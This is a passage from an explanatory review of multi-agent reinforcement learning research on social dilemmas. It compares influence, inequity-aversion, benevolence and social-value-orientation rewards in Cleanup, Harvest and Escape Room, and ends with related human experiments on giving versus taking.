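The gains in the table also overstate what the influence reward contributed. Each version gave agents something else that selfish agents lacked, such as knowledge of distant agents' actions, a message channel or practice at predicting others. Jaques and colleagues trained control groups with these additions but no influence reward. Knowing others' actions and learning to predict them both raised the collective reward somewhat. The influence agents still did better than their controls in all three experiments, although in the communication experiment the lead was significant only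 for most of training. The controls' results appear only as learning curves, so the table can't be corrected for them.

The researchers left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to eat, so that failure doesn't explain the high Harvest scores. They also multiplied each group's collective reward by its equality score, which gives a poor result when high returns are concentrated in one or two agents. The influence agents still came out ahead on this measure.

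### Signals from the orchard

To see how influence led to cooperation, Jaques and colleagues looked at recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group trained with the basic version, only one agent had the influence reward. The other four kept moving while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple.

This made its movements informative. In one case, the influencer headed for an apple outside another agent's field of view, and that agent changed its plans. In another, an agent cleaning the river couldn't see whether any apples had grown. The influencer could see the whole orchard but did not move towards it, which indicated that there were no apples. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for whether apples are present, compare it to the waggle dance of bees, and report a similar effect in Harvest.

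A code like this could save cleaners time and get them more of the apples they helped to grow. If the walk between the river and the orchard takes 15 steps, a cleaner that checks for apples and finds none loses 30 steps, during which about 15 new cells of waste appear in the river at the 2018 rate. A cleaner that uses the code may also learn more quickly that cleaning leads to reward, because it gets apples sooner after the work.

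However, the signal alone gives no agent a reason to clean. An agent that already spends all its time in the orchard can see the apples and loses nothing by staying there. Signalling can explain how a group benefits more from the cleaning it does, but not why free-riders would start to clean. This might be why the basic version of the influence reward helped less in Cleanup than inequity aversion did, since inequity aversion reduces what free-riders gain.

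The recordings also can't show how much of the gain came from signalling. One could test this in a trained group by withholding information about the influencer's actions from agents that can't see the influencer. If the signal matters, the collective reward should fall.

In Harvest, the influencer's habit of standing still suggests a simpler explanation. An agent that moves only some of the time probably eats more slowly, which gives the patches time to regrow even if no other agent reads its movements as a signal. Leaving out runs in which an agent ate nothing would not rule this out, since several agents could still have eaten slowly in the remaining runs. But slower eating is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the communication version scored 951 in Harvest and its agents could gain influence by sending symbols, without standing still.

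Coordination was easier to see in the messages than in the recordings. With the influence reward, agents paired symbols with actions more consistently. Their symbols also predicted what other agents did next, but only in steps with above-average influence, which made up less than 10% of the total. In the control groups, symbols had almost no relation to other agents' actions. Listeners in the influence-reward groups therefore ignored most messages and responded to a few, as we would expect if messages only occasionally contain something they need to know.

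### Influence can help or harm

Jaques and colleagues also tested the influence reward in a small environment where one agent starts locked in a box. The other agent can eat apples, which never run out, or use a special action to open the box. After training, the selfish agent never opened it. The agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and both agents could then eat.

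The influencer's reward does not include what the other agent earns, even though opening the box looks altruistic. Opening it earned the influencer a reward because a free agent behaves differently from a locked-up one. An action that locked a free agent in would also change that agent's behaviour, so it could earn an influence reward too. The test also involves no social dilemma, since the apples never run out and the influencer gives up very little by freeing the other agent.

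Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the result may depend on the environment and on the weight given to influence relative to the game's reward. In Harvest, for instance, an agent could change another's route by blocking it or by eating the apple it was heading for. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also describes the influence reward as a reward for affecting others, whether or not anybody benefits.

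They argue that the communication version avoids this problem. A listener can ignore any message, and its movements train only on the game's reward, so it should learn to respond only when doing so helps it. They found some support in 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. Agents that responded more to messages also earned more themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. (Some of this could arise because well-trained agents are better both at using messages and at finding apples.)

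Even if messages help the listener, they may not help the group. In Harvest, a symbol might lead another agent to the last apple in a patch. That agent gains an apple, but eating it destroys the patch. The argument also assumes that the same agents keep meeting. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker gains nothing from unreliable messages if listeners learn to ignore them, but that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

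The argument doesn't work for the basic version in Cleanup, because the best settings there also rewarded the agents that responded to the influencer. These agents therefore had a reason to follow its movements even when doing so got them no apples.

### Different settings for different games

That extra reward for responding is one of several settings that differed between the games:

| Best setting found | Cleanup | Harvest |
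|---|---|---|
| Basic: influencers among the five agents | 1 | 3 |
| Basic: reward for responding to an influencer | yes | no |
| Communication: weight on influence | 2.75 | 4.83 |
| Communication: weight on the game's reward when choosing symbols | 0 | 1 |
| Model: weight on influence | 0.62 | 2.52 |

The numbers of influencers fit the signalling account fairly well. In Cleanup, one agent that can see the orchard is enough to inform all the others. In Harvest, the apples are spread over a larger part of the map, so several agents may have something to report. But Jaques and colleagues found these numbers through a random search that varied many settings at once, so another search might have produced different ones. They also give no separate results for one, two, three and four influencers.

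The weights differ more consistently between the games, with the best weight on influence higher in Harvest for both the communication and the model version. If the signalling account is right, one might expect the opposite, since agents at the river in Cleanup can't see the orchard and have a greater need for signals. But the higher weight doesn't prove that influence matters more in Harvest. Apples are available there from the first step, so the bonus may just have to be larger to compete with the game's reward.

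### Does the model version draw agents together?

The model version may have done poorly in Harvest because it counts influence only on agents that are in view. It has this limit because an agent predicts others' behavior less accurately when it can't see them. Jaques and colleagues note that the limit might encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also like to be near each other. But staying close could be harmful in Harvest, where patches last longer when agents spread out, as the more altruistic agents did in McKee and colleagues' study.

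The incentive could be strong. With the Harvest weight of 2.52 and the average influence of 0.25 from the scout example, an influencer would receive about 0.63 per step from each visible agent that responds, which is more than half the reward for an apple. An agent that moved off to an untouched patch would lose this whole bonus. The 0.25 is invented, and real influence may have been much lower, but even a small bonus on every step can add up to the reward for many apples over an episode.

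The results fit this idea. The basic version also counted influence on agents out of view, so agents had no such reason to stay close, and it had the best Harvest score of the three. Jaques and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which an agent rewarded for control over a video-game player's future position mostly stayed near the player.

But nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis. The two versions also differ in that the model version relies on imperfect predictions and gives the influence reward to all five agents. Its weight on influence also took much longer to reach full strength in its best Harvest setting than in its Cleanup setting. Crowding should cause trouble in Cleanup too, where some agents have to be at the river while others eat, yet the model version did best there. For the hypothesis to hold, agents in Cleanup must either have stayed apart anyway or have lost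 little by moving between the river and the orchard together.

One could test whether crowding is the cause by training the basic version in Harvest with the same restriction to visible agents. If it is, the agents should move closer together and the collective reward should fall well below 1,073.

### Later tests of influence

There is little independent evidence from the two games. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the influence reward as a baseline in Cleanup and Harvest. Their own method lets agents reward and punish each other, and encourages agents that behave alike in the game to give similar rewards and punishments. It reached stable cooperation after about 5 million samples. They accept that the influence reward can produce cooperation but say it takes around 100 million samples, a figure they take from the original work. Their comparison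 therefore shows that agents learn slowly with the influence reward, but it doesn't confirm the final scores.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested agents with and without intrinsic rewards in both games. It combined curiosity with empowerment, a family of rewards for control that includes influence. The thesis found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a difference, and its agents failed in Harvest whatever their reward. But they used PPO, a newer policy-gradient method, with untuned settings, while the 2018 influence results came from A3C after a long search for good settings. The two findings therefore don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit may depend on the learning algorithm or on careful tuning.

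The open-source version of the games that Vinitsky, Jaques and others released doesn't settle this either. A copy of its documentation, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, includes results only for untuned PPO and lists A3C as untested.

Tasks in which agents have no conflicting interests test the coordination claim more directly. If rewarding influence works by improving coordination, it should do well there. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, compared it with three other methods on two such tasks, with ten runs each. In one, two agents have to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. The influence agents scored 87, with a standard deviation of 66, while the best method scored 147. In the other, both agents have to get into the same room through doors controlled by switches. The influence agents succeeded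 25% of the time, the lowest rate of the four methods, compared with 68% for the best method.

These results count against a broad version of the fourth explanation, in which rewarding influence helps wherever agents need to coordinate. They are weaker evidence about signalling, because the agents in both tasks already knew where their partner was and so had little to tell each other. The main difficulty was finding a reward that comes only after a long series of correct joint moves. The method that performed best was Fayad and Ibrahim's own, and its rewards were designed for exploration.

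Researchers have kept developing influence rewards, but mostly for problems other than social dilemmas. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity to help groups explore. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for cooperative teams, compares what teammates would do after an agent's actual action and after an alternative, then filters the difference by whether the team did better than expected. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines an agent's influence on another's action with how much that action is worth to the team. Despite its name, the "empathetic influence" in the 2026 experiments of Mohamed and colleagues is a benevolent reward and doesn't measure influence on actions.

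Unlike the 2018 reward, the rewards in *MAGIC* and *CARGO* give an agent little for an effect that doesn't benefit the team. In Harvest or Cleanup, a check like this would have to use the group's total reward or something close to it. It would discourage harmful influence, but the reward would then depend on what other agents earn, so one could no longer credit an improvement to signalling and coordination alone.

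## What happens when the same rewards are compared across games

The studies behind the four explanations used different maps, learners and weights, so their rewards are hard to compare. Mohamed and colleagues removed many of these differences by training one kind of learner with three social rewards in three games. Cooperating means volunteering in Escape Room, working in Cleanup and holding back in Harvest.

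If contributing and refraining need different rewards, as the first explanation holds, a reward that works in Escape Room and Cleanup should do badly in Harvest. If concern for others only has to be strong enough, one reward should work in all three games. The comparison didn't include an influence reward, so it tests the fourth explanation only indirectly.

### Escape Room

Yang and colleagues introduced this game in 2020. At each step, each of five agents stays put, pulls a lever or stands at a door. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. The best total is 17, when three agents lose 1 each and two get 10 each.

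Suppose two agents are pulling the lever, two are at the door, and the fifth is deciding whether to pull. If it pulls, the door opens, and it loses 1 while the two at the door gain 20 in total. Pulling is therefore worthwhile if it gives every other agent's reward a weight of just over 0.05. If nobody else is pulling, no weight is enough, because one agent can't open the door alone. Learners still see the benefit early on, since five agents acting at random would open the door on about 21% of steps. Escape Room therefore has Cleanup's free-rider problem but hardly any of its start-up problem.

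Guilt can also make an agent volunteer. An agent that stands by while two others pull gets further ahead of them with every failed attempt, so its penalty grows until the door opens. Guilt must not be too strong, though, or nobody will want to leave. At a guilt weight of 1, an agent that gets 10 at the door loses

$$\frac{1}{4}\times(11+11+11) = 8.25$$

for being 11 ahead of each puller, which leaves 1.75.

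### True and estimated rewards

The benevolent reward adds $\alpha\,\bar e_{-i}$ to an agent's own reward, where $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average smoothed reward of the other agents. Inequity aversion combines the guilt and envy penalties from 2018. The SVO reward is linear:

$$u_i = r_i + \alpha\left(\cos\phi\; e_i + \sin\phi\;\bar e_{-i}\right).$$

Unlike the 2020 target angle, this sum depends on the size of the rewards as well as how they are divided. It also adds weight to the agent's own reward, so the agent's loss from volunteering counts for more. In the Escape Room example, a benevolent agent pulls the lever if $\alpha$ is above 0.2, while an SVO agent at 45° needs an $\alpha$ above about 0.35.

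All of these rewards depend on what other agents earn. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could manage without being given that information. In one set of experiments, each agent had access to the others' true rewards. In another, each agent learned a model that predicted its own reward from its observations and actions, then used the model to estimate the other agents' rewards from theirs. The estimates can be accurate in these games because an apple, a lever or a hit from the beam is worth the same to every agent.

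The researchers used the estimates either to add the social term to the agent's reward, as in earlier work, or to change the policy update while leaving the reward alone. The changed update made an action more likely when the others then did better than expected. Some agents also had a *look-ahead*, which adds a guess about future earnings to each agent's smoothed reward.

They picked the weights for each game on three random seeds and then trained each chosen setting from scratch in eight new runs. All agents saw the whole map. The table gives the mean collective return with 95% intervals:

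| Added reward | Escape Room | Cleanup (5 agents) | Harvest (7 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 248 ± 198 | 211 ± 2 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 ± 0.0 | 1,530 ± 289 | 657 ± 86 |
| SVO, true rewards | 14.9 ± 5.0 | 1,405 ± 316 | 744 ± 128 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 ± 0.0 | 964 ± 107 | −1,935 ± 4,576 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 ± 3.0 | 1,286 ± 141 | 416 ± 86 |
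| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 17.0 ± 0.0 | 1,353 ± 93 | 271 ± 66 |

### Benevolence carried over, inequity aversion did not

With true rewards, benevolence raised output from zero to the optimum in Escape Room, about sixfold in Cleanup and threefold in Harvest. SVO did about as well. This favours the third explanation, because a reward with no special connection to cleaning or restraint worked for both.

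Inequity aversion reached the optimum in Escape Room and almost quadrupled output in Cleanup, but it failed in Harvest. Where it worked, the best settings used guilt and little or no envy. In Escape Room, the best setting had a guilt weight of 1 and no envy. In Cleanup with true rewards, it had a guilt weight of 0.03 and no envy for both three and seven agents. These results fit the first explanation's claim that guilt encourages contribution, but fit poorly with its claim that envy protects a commons.

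The mean of −1,935 in Harvest is misleading, however. The half-width of its interval is 2.365 times the mean, as it would be if seven of the eight runs ended near zero and one accounted for the whole loss. That run would have ended at about −15,500, equivalent to roughly 300 hits per episode at a loss of 51 each. Mohamed and colleagues write that these agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Judging by the interval, most groups almost stopped harvesting and only one did much firing.

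The envious 2018 groups also lost a lot of reward to fines, but they ate more apples than selfish groups. Most of the 2026 groups seem to have eaten hardly any apples, which also keeps both penalties close to zero.

The inequity-averse agents may have failed partly because of the weights the researchers tried. With both weights at zero, an inequity-averse agent is the same as a selfish one, and selfish groups collected 211. A search that included weak enough penalties should therefore not have ended far below 211. The researchers tried 40 settings in Harvest across all rewards, compared with 108 in five-agent Cleanup. The penalties they chose were harmful, but weaker ones might not be.

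Benevolence in Harvest was also less reliable than it looks in the table. With the estimated benevolent term added to the reward but no look-ahead, the mean was −1,604, with an interval of ±4,721. By the same arithmetic, one run collapsed and the other seven averaged about 390. With nine agents instead of seven, benevolence ended at −2,268 even with true rewards, while SVO ended at −1,720 and inequity aversion at −12,818.

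The third explanation doesn't fully account for these collapses. A larger group may need more concern for others before its members hold back, so too little concern might explain why a group strips the map. But it can't explain why benevolent agents end up far below zero when selfish ones don't, because a benevolent agent loses reward when it fires at someone, and loses more if its concern is stronger.

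The chosen weights raise another problem for that explanation. Seven benevolent agents in Cleanup produced 2,609 apples at $\alpha = 0.03$, compared with 313 for selfish agents. Smoothing counts each apple over many steps, so we have to convert this weight before comparing it with others. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, another agent's apple was worth about 0.07 of one's own, and it was worth at most about 0.25 for any $\lambda$ below 1. Willis and colleagues had put the threshold for seven agents in Cleanup higher, between 0.40 and 0.50. But their agents had already learned to be selfish and their river was harder to keep clean, so we can't assume that a threshold measured in one version of Cleanup holds in another.

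The SVO results in Escape Room fit the threshold view better. With true rewards and $\alpha = 1$, the mean and interval are consistent with seven runs at the optimum and one at zero. With estimated rewards and the look-ahead, the researchers chose a much weaker weight, at which pulling the lever still counted as a loss. Those groups reached only about half the optimum.

### Who eats and who cleans

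The benevolent groups that collected 1,530 apples in Cleanup left their poorest agent with nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

To take such differences into account, Mohamed and colleagues also measured *Nash welfare*, a geometric mean of the agents' returns:

$$W = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1+\max(R_i + c,\,0)\bigr)\right) - 1.$$

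The constant $c$ is 0 in every game except Escape Room, where it is 5 so that an agent that lost reward by pulling the lever doesn't count as having nothing. If five agents earn 300 each, $W$ is 300. If they earn 500, 500, 400, 100 and 0, the total is the same but $W$ is only about 99. $W$ is very sensitive to the lowest earnings, so giving the last agent a single apple would raise it to about 114.

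| Added reward | Cleanup: Nash welfare | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: Nash welfare | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 5 | 30 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 70 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| SVO, true rewards | 65 | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 178 | 96 | 0.2 | −771 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 214 | 83 | 36 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 270 | 252 | 15 | 0.3 |

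In Cleanup, inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead did best on both measures. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. These groups collected 12% fewer apples on average than the benevolent groups, but the intervals overlap, so sharing the work may not have reduced the harvest.

Both results add to the evidence that agents don't need different motives to do well in Cleanup. Agents with identical benevolent rewards split into eaters and cleaners, and agents that didn't split collected nearly as much.

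Escape Room requires different roles within an episode, since the agents that pull the lever can't be at the door. In groups that solved the game, the same three agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. To spread the losses, the researchers gave each agent a running record of everyone's returns over past episodes and reduced its gains when it had been ahead. With estimated rewards and this inequity aversion, the agents shared the lever role in all eight runs. The lowest return of any agent rose from -1 to 1.27 per episode, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

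The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If agents choose independently, exactly three of the five will pull in

$$10\times0.35^3\times0.65^2 \approx 18\%$$

of episodes, and the observed share was also 18%. In a separate test with benevolent agents, letting them see how far ahead they had been, or giving them all one accurate record, hardly changed the total. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents need a way to agree on who pulls this time. This supports the fourth explanation's premise that concern for others can leave a coordination problem unsolved. An influence reward with messages would be a natural thing to try here.

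### A control that ignores the other agents

In Harvest, benevolent groups collected 657 apples on average, but one agent ate about 560 of them, so the group's Nash welfare was well below that of selfish agents. The apples lasted longer, as the mean step at which agents ate them rose from 46 to 195. But as with the altruistic agents from 2020, this may be because fewer agents harvested rather than because they picked more carefully.

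Among learners in Harvest, the highest Nash welfare, 42, came from control groups whose added reward did not involve other agents. Mohamed and colleagues set the SVO angle to 0°, which leaves $r_i + \alpha e_i$, so an agent gets extra reward only for its own recent apples. The poorest agent in these groups earned 31, also the highest for any learner in the game. The groups collected 302 apples, about 90 more than agents with no added reward.

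The researchers included this control to check whether gains came from the social part of a reward or only from rescaling an agent's own reward. They warn that high welfare in Harvest is not evidence of cooperation. Agents using inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead collected 271 apples, fewer than the control, so rescaling alone could explain their small lead over selfish agents. Agents with benevolence in the policy update collected 416, but their interval overlaps with the control's. Only benevolence and SVO with true rewards were clearly better than the control.

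### Judging agents by what they have earned or will earn

Inequity aversion has a particular weakness in Cleanup. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents true rewards and a strong guilt penalty, the agents stopped eating apples. They think this happened because the smoothed reward counts only past earnings. An agent that has just eaten therefore appears to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner.

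When an agent is ahead of all the others, collecting one more apple increases its guilt penalty on every later step until the apple's effect on its smoothed reward fades. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, these losses add up to roughly 14.5 times the guilt weight, so the apple is a net loss once the weight exceeds about 0.07. The weight chosen for three and seven agents, 0.03, is below this threshold.

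The look-ahead is meant to correct the comparison. It replaces each smoothed reward $e_j$ with

$$x_j = e_j + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\, V(o_j'),$$

where $V(o_j')$ is what the observing agent would expect to earn in the other agent's next position. With five agents in Cleanup, adding the look-ahead to inequity aversion with estimated rewards doubled the collective return.

It is less clear why this works. The formula as printed also adds such a value to the agent's own score, so the gap shrinks only if the cleaner's position is worth more than the eater's. Suppose an agent has been eating an apple every other step, with a smoothed reward of about 8.4. Its gap to a cleaner closes completely only if the cleaner's position is worth about 50 more than its own, which is the value of eating at that rate from then on. That would require the two agents to be about to swap places.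 The look-ahead might therefore favour taking turns, which would fit the even division of work, but the researchers say they haven't tested their own explanation directly.

The results for other group sizes complicate it further:

| Inequity aversion in Cleanup | 3 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 820 ± 37 | 345 ± 296 |
| Estimates, no look-ahead | not listed | 1,069 ± 116 |
| Estimates with look-ahead | 664 ± 213 | 1,006 ± 133 |

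With three agents, true rewards without a look-ahead worked at least as well. With seven, agents with estimated rewards did well with or without the look-ahead. They also had a guilt weight of 0.1, compared with 0.03 for agents with true rewards. So something other than the look-ahead must explain much of the difference at that size.

The look-ahead hurt performance when each agent saw only a 15-by-15-cell window. In Cleanup, agents without memory that had estimated rewards, inequity aversion and the look-ahead earned nothing. Removing the look-ahead raised the average to 111 apples. Agents with true rewards and no look-ahead collected 573, and adding the look-ahead reduced that to zero too.

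The reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The researchers instead blame the predictions of future earnings. An agent had to predict another's earnings while seeing a different part of the map, and guilty agents then responded to earnings gaps that didn't exist. Benevolence in the policy update still worked under the same restriction, yielding about 1,280 apples.

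### Other ways of looking ahead

An agent doesn't have to guess another's prospects from a single view. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, agents train on the discounted rewards that each agent actually goes on to receive in the episode. For two agents, the objective is

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

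A lower $\alpha$ makes an agent more altruistic, and a lower $\rho$ makes it care more about equality. In both games $\alpha$ was 0.3, and in Cleanup $\rho$ was 0.2. With the Cleanup settings, an agent that gets 40 while the other gets 10 has a utility of 15.8, compared with 25 if both get 25.

These agents also saw only 15 by 15 cells, but looking ahead did not hurt them. In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning action failed half the time, pairs with the new reward collected about 310 points per episode, compared with 140 for inequity-averse pairs and 120 for selfish ones. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with the new reward, but in only two of ten with inequity aversion. In Harvest, agents with the new reward collected about 720 points, compared with 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed.

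The study appeared in July 2026 but carries the heading of a 2022 conference, so its baselines are older than its date suggests. It also doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the inequity-averse agents looked back and had no altruistic term, and either difference could explain their lower scores.

The researchers varied altruism and fairness separately within their own method. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, although extreme altruism made the division very unequal. More concern for fairness evened out the work without changing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, enough altruism prevented the late drop in output, whereas fairness had little effect over most of its range. Selfish pairs in Harvest already had an equality score of 0.99, so a dislike of inequality gave them little reason to change. These results support the first explanation's claim that inequality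 is a poor guide to overharvesting, but they also suggest that altruism can increase cooperation in both kinds of game when fairness can't.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, compared backward- and forward-looking inputs more directly. They trained populations of 50 agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with five playing at a time. A small neural network computed an added reward from either all five players' smoothed past rewards or the players' own estimates of their future rewards. A process modelled on natural selection adjusted the network's weights. Each player estimated its own future reward, so no player had to interpret another's view, unlike in the 2026 look-ahead.

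In Harvest, the forward-looking input reduced equality and increased use of the beam. Looking ahead therefore does not help in every game, even when agents know their own prospects best.

The selection method also mattered. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) summarises the result by saying that altruistic rewards did not evolve when selection depended only on each individual's earnings, but could evolve when group members' earnings were counted together. In one version, Wang and colleagues gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total, while each player's policy still competed on its own return.

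Their study also hints at the smoothing rate that Hughes and colleagues left unspecified in 2018. The backward-looking version kept 97.5% of the running sum at each step, so an apple's contribution halved in about 27 steps instead of 11. If the 2018 experiments used the same rate, a guilt weight of 0.05 would have had an effective strength of about 2. Under the simple condition in the first explanation, that is enough to sustain cooperation once three of the other four agents cooperate. Hughes worked on both studies, so a similar rate is plausible, but the later paper doesn't confirm it.

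### When agents start from unequal positions

Inequity aversion did badly in another recent comparison, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. Averaged over four seeds, groups of four inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup and made only marginal progress in Harvest. Groups trained on the collective return did learn to produce apples in Cleanup. In Harvest, the inequity-averse groups had the most equal returns of all seven methods, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087, but those returns were low.

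This appears to contradict the 2018 result for guilt in Cleanup, but the penalties may have differed. The printed formula compares the agents' rewards on a single step, without smoothing them over time. If the code does the same, an agent that eats an apple while the other three don't gets 1 more than each of them, so the apple is worth $1-\beta$ to it, and each of the others loses $\alpha/3$. The guilt penalty then lowers the apple's value by the same amount whether the agent has just spent 100 steps cleaning or has never left the orchard, so agents can't learn from it that cleaning would reduce inequality.

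The study also changed the starting positions. Two agents always began near the waste and two near the orchard, so they could earn different amounts even if they were equally willing to cooperate. *Fairness over Equality* argues that penalties for inequality can then encourage defection, and illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner gets five extra years whatever happens. The rewards are the years in prison, counted as negative numbers:

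| | Prisoner B cooperates | Prisoner B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner A cooperates | A −1, B −6 | A −3, B −5 |
| Prisoner A defects | A 0, B −8 | A −2, B −7 |

If both cooperate, B is 5 years behind A. By defecting, B saves a year and narrows the gap to 2, so an envy weight of $\alpha$ raises B's gain from 1 to $1+3\alpha$. Without the five extra years, B would start level with A, and envy would add nothing to the gain from defecting. Guilt can still keep A cooperating if its weight is above 1/3, because defecting would widen A's lead from 5 to 8. Guilt has no effect on B, because B is never ahead.

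Before comparing agents, *Fairness over Equality* rescales each agent's smoothed reward to the range between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. An agent with poor opportunities then no longer looks exploited just because it earns less. The paper reports that cooperation emerged faster in unequal games with its changes, which also included stronger social penalties for agents with more effect on the environment.

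## Which differences between the experiments could produce the pattern

Harvest and Cleanup differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why a reward works in one and not the other. In the 2018 experiments, guilt helped cooperation much more in Cleanup than in Harvest. Cleanup requires work instead of restraint, starts without apples, and has its work and its apples in different places, and any of these differences could be the reason. The table lists seven differences and the explanation that relies on each.

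| Feature | Harvest | Cleanup | Explanation that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What cooperation takes | Leaving apples alone | Cleaning the river | Guilt and envy: guilt prompts acts, fines enforce restraint |
| Resource at the start | Map full of apples | No apples until somebody cleans | Guilt and envy: it decides which habit agents learn first |
| Delay before the benefit | 20 to 200 steps on average for a new apple | Time to clear enough waste, grow apples and walk back | Guilt and envy: the penalty gives an early warning |
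| Reversible damage | No, an emptied patch stays empty for the episode | Yes, cleaning restores growth | Thresholds: it affects how much a defector costs the group |
| Different roles | Everyone can follow one rule | Some clean while others eat, or they take turns | Roles |
| Place of work and reward | The same | Far apart | Signalling: cleaners can't see the orchard |
| Aim of a fine | Can hit an agent as it strips a patch | Hits an eater, whose offence is that it isn't cleaning | Guilt and envy: fines teach restraint but not work |

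Two games give one comparison. Even if the seven effects simply added up, it would take at least eight games to tell them apart.

Escape Room, the lever game that Mohamed and colleagues added in 2026, narrows the list a little. Agents trained with guilt solved it, although the door opens on the same step as the third pull and there is no map to cross. So guilt can help without a long delay or a walk between work and reward. But Escape Room shares three other features with Cleanup: cooperating means acting, nobody earns anything until somebody has acted, and the agents have to do different things. Any of the three could explain why guilt worked in both games.

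Four of the seven rows belong to the guilt-and-envy explanation, so it could fit the pattern even if something else is the cause. There is little direct evidence for the row on fines. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why fines might fall mostly on defectors. Agents that avoid the punisher may end up cooperating, as in Harvest, and punishers avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. Hughes and colleagues add that policing can start only where agents learn to defect before they learn to cooperate. The threat of retaliation doesn't depend on apples or rivers, so it should protect punishers equally in Harvest and Cleanup. The avoidance argument does depend on the map, because an agent that flees a patch in Harvest lets the apples there regrow, but one that flees the orchard in Cleanup still has to discover cleaning, even if it ends up beside the river.

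### Giving and taking with equal payoffs

Experiments with people can isolate the difference in the first row of the table, because a giving game and a taking game can have identical payoffs. The linear public goods game and its taking version are one example. Dawes calls such games "give some" and "take some" in *Social Dilemmas*.

*The (un)willingness to reward cooperation and punish non-cooperation* (Molenmaker, 2017) used a matched pair of this kind to test how onlookers respond. In one version, players A and B each had 100 coins to keep or contribute to a pool. In the other, each could take up to 100 coins from a pool of 200. In both versions, the final pool grew by half and the two players split it equally.

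Students at Leiden University, observing as third parties, were told either that A had contributed 80 coins and B 20, or that A had taken 20 and B 80. Both decisions were invented. In each case the pool held 100 coins and grew to 150, so A finished with 95 and B with 155.

Each student had 200 coins and could spend some of them on one of the two players. For some students, each coin spent took 3 away from that player, and for the others it added 3. Spending 20 coins would have closed the gap between A and B by either route. The analysis covered 120 students:

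| | Contributing version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who punished | 16 of 30 | 23 of 29 |
| Students who rewarded | 30 of 31 | 23 of 30 |
| Average coins spent on punishment | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Average coins spent on reward | 37.4 | 23.0 |

More students chose to punish when players took from the pool than when they contributed to it (p = 0.035), and more chose to reward when players contributed (p = 0.02). Rewards were also larger when players contributed (p = 0.003). The size of punishments did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), and Molenmaker notes that Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter also found no difference in 2011.

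In a second experiment, 114 students could choose between rewarding and punishing. Most rewarded, both in the version where players contributed (43 rewarded, 10 punished) and in the version where they took (40 rewarded, 14 punished). Counting punishments as negative, students spent an average of 32.6 coins in the contributing version and 17.6 in the taking version. This difference was significant (p = 0.042) but explained only 3% of the variance.

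This resembles the 2018 pattern, in which punishment suited Harvest and not Cleanup, but it can't have the same cause. The gap between A and B was 60 coins in both versions, and every other number that an inequity penalty uses was also the same in both. An onlooker who followed the Fehr–Schmidt formula would therefore have behaved identically in both. Molenmaker's explanation is that people treat the coins as private property in one version and as shared property in the other, so they admire a player who gives up private coins and resent one who takes shared ones. An agent in Harvest trains on apples and fines, and has no concept of who owned the apples first.

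The experiments also measured what people were willing to do, not whether it worked. The players had already made their only decision, so they could not learn anything from a punishment. The students did not give or take anything themselves. Molenmaker cites a study that comes closer to testing this. Leliveld, Van Dijk and Van Beest found in 2012 that bargainers were less willing to allocate money to themselves when it had initially belonged to their opponent, which is again a matter of ownership.

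For learning agents, the more important difference between giving and taking may be the effect of doing nothing. A player who does nothing keeps all 100 coins in the contributing version, which is full defection, but leaves all 100 in the pool in the taking version, which is full cooperation. Similarly, in the grid games, an idle agent fails to clean the river in Cleanup but spares the apples in Harvest. A penalty strong enough to make agents passive will therefore preserve the apples in Harvest but leave the river dirty in Cleanup, whatever the penalty was designed to do. Molenmaker's students reacted to decisions that had already been made, so their behaviour doesn't test this.

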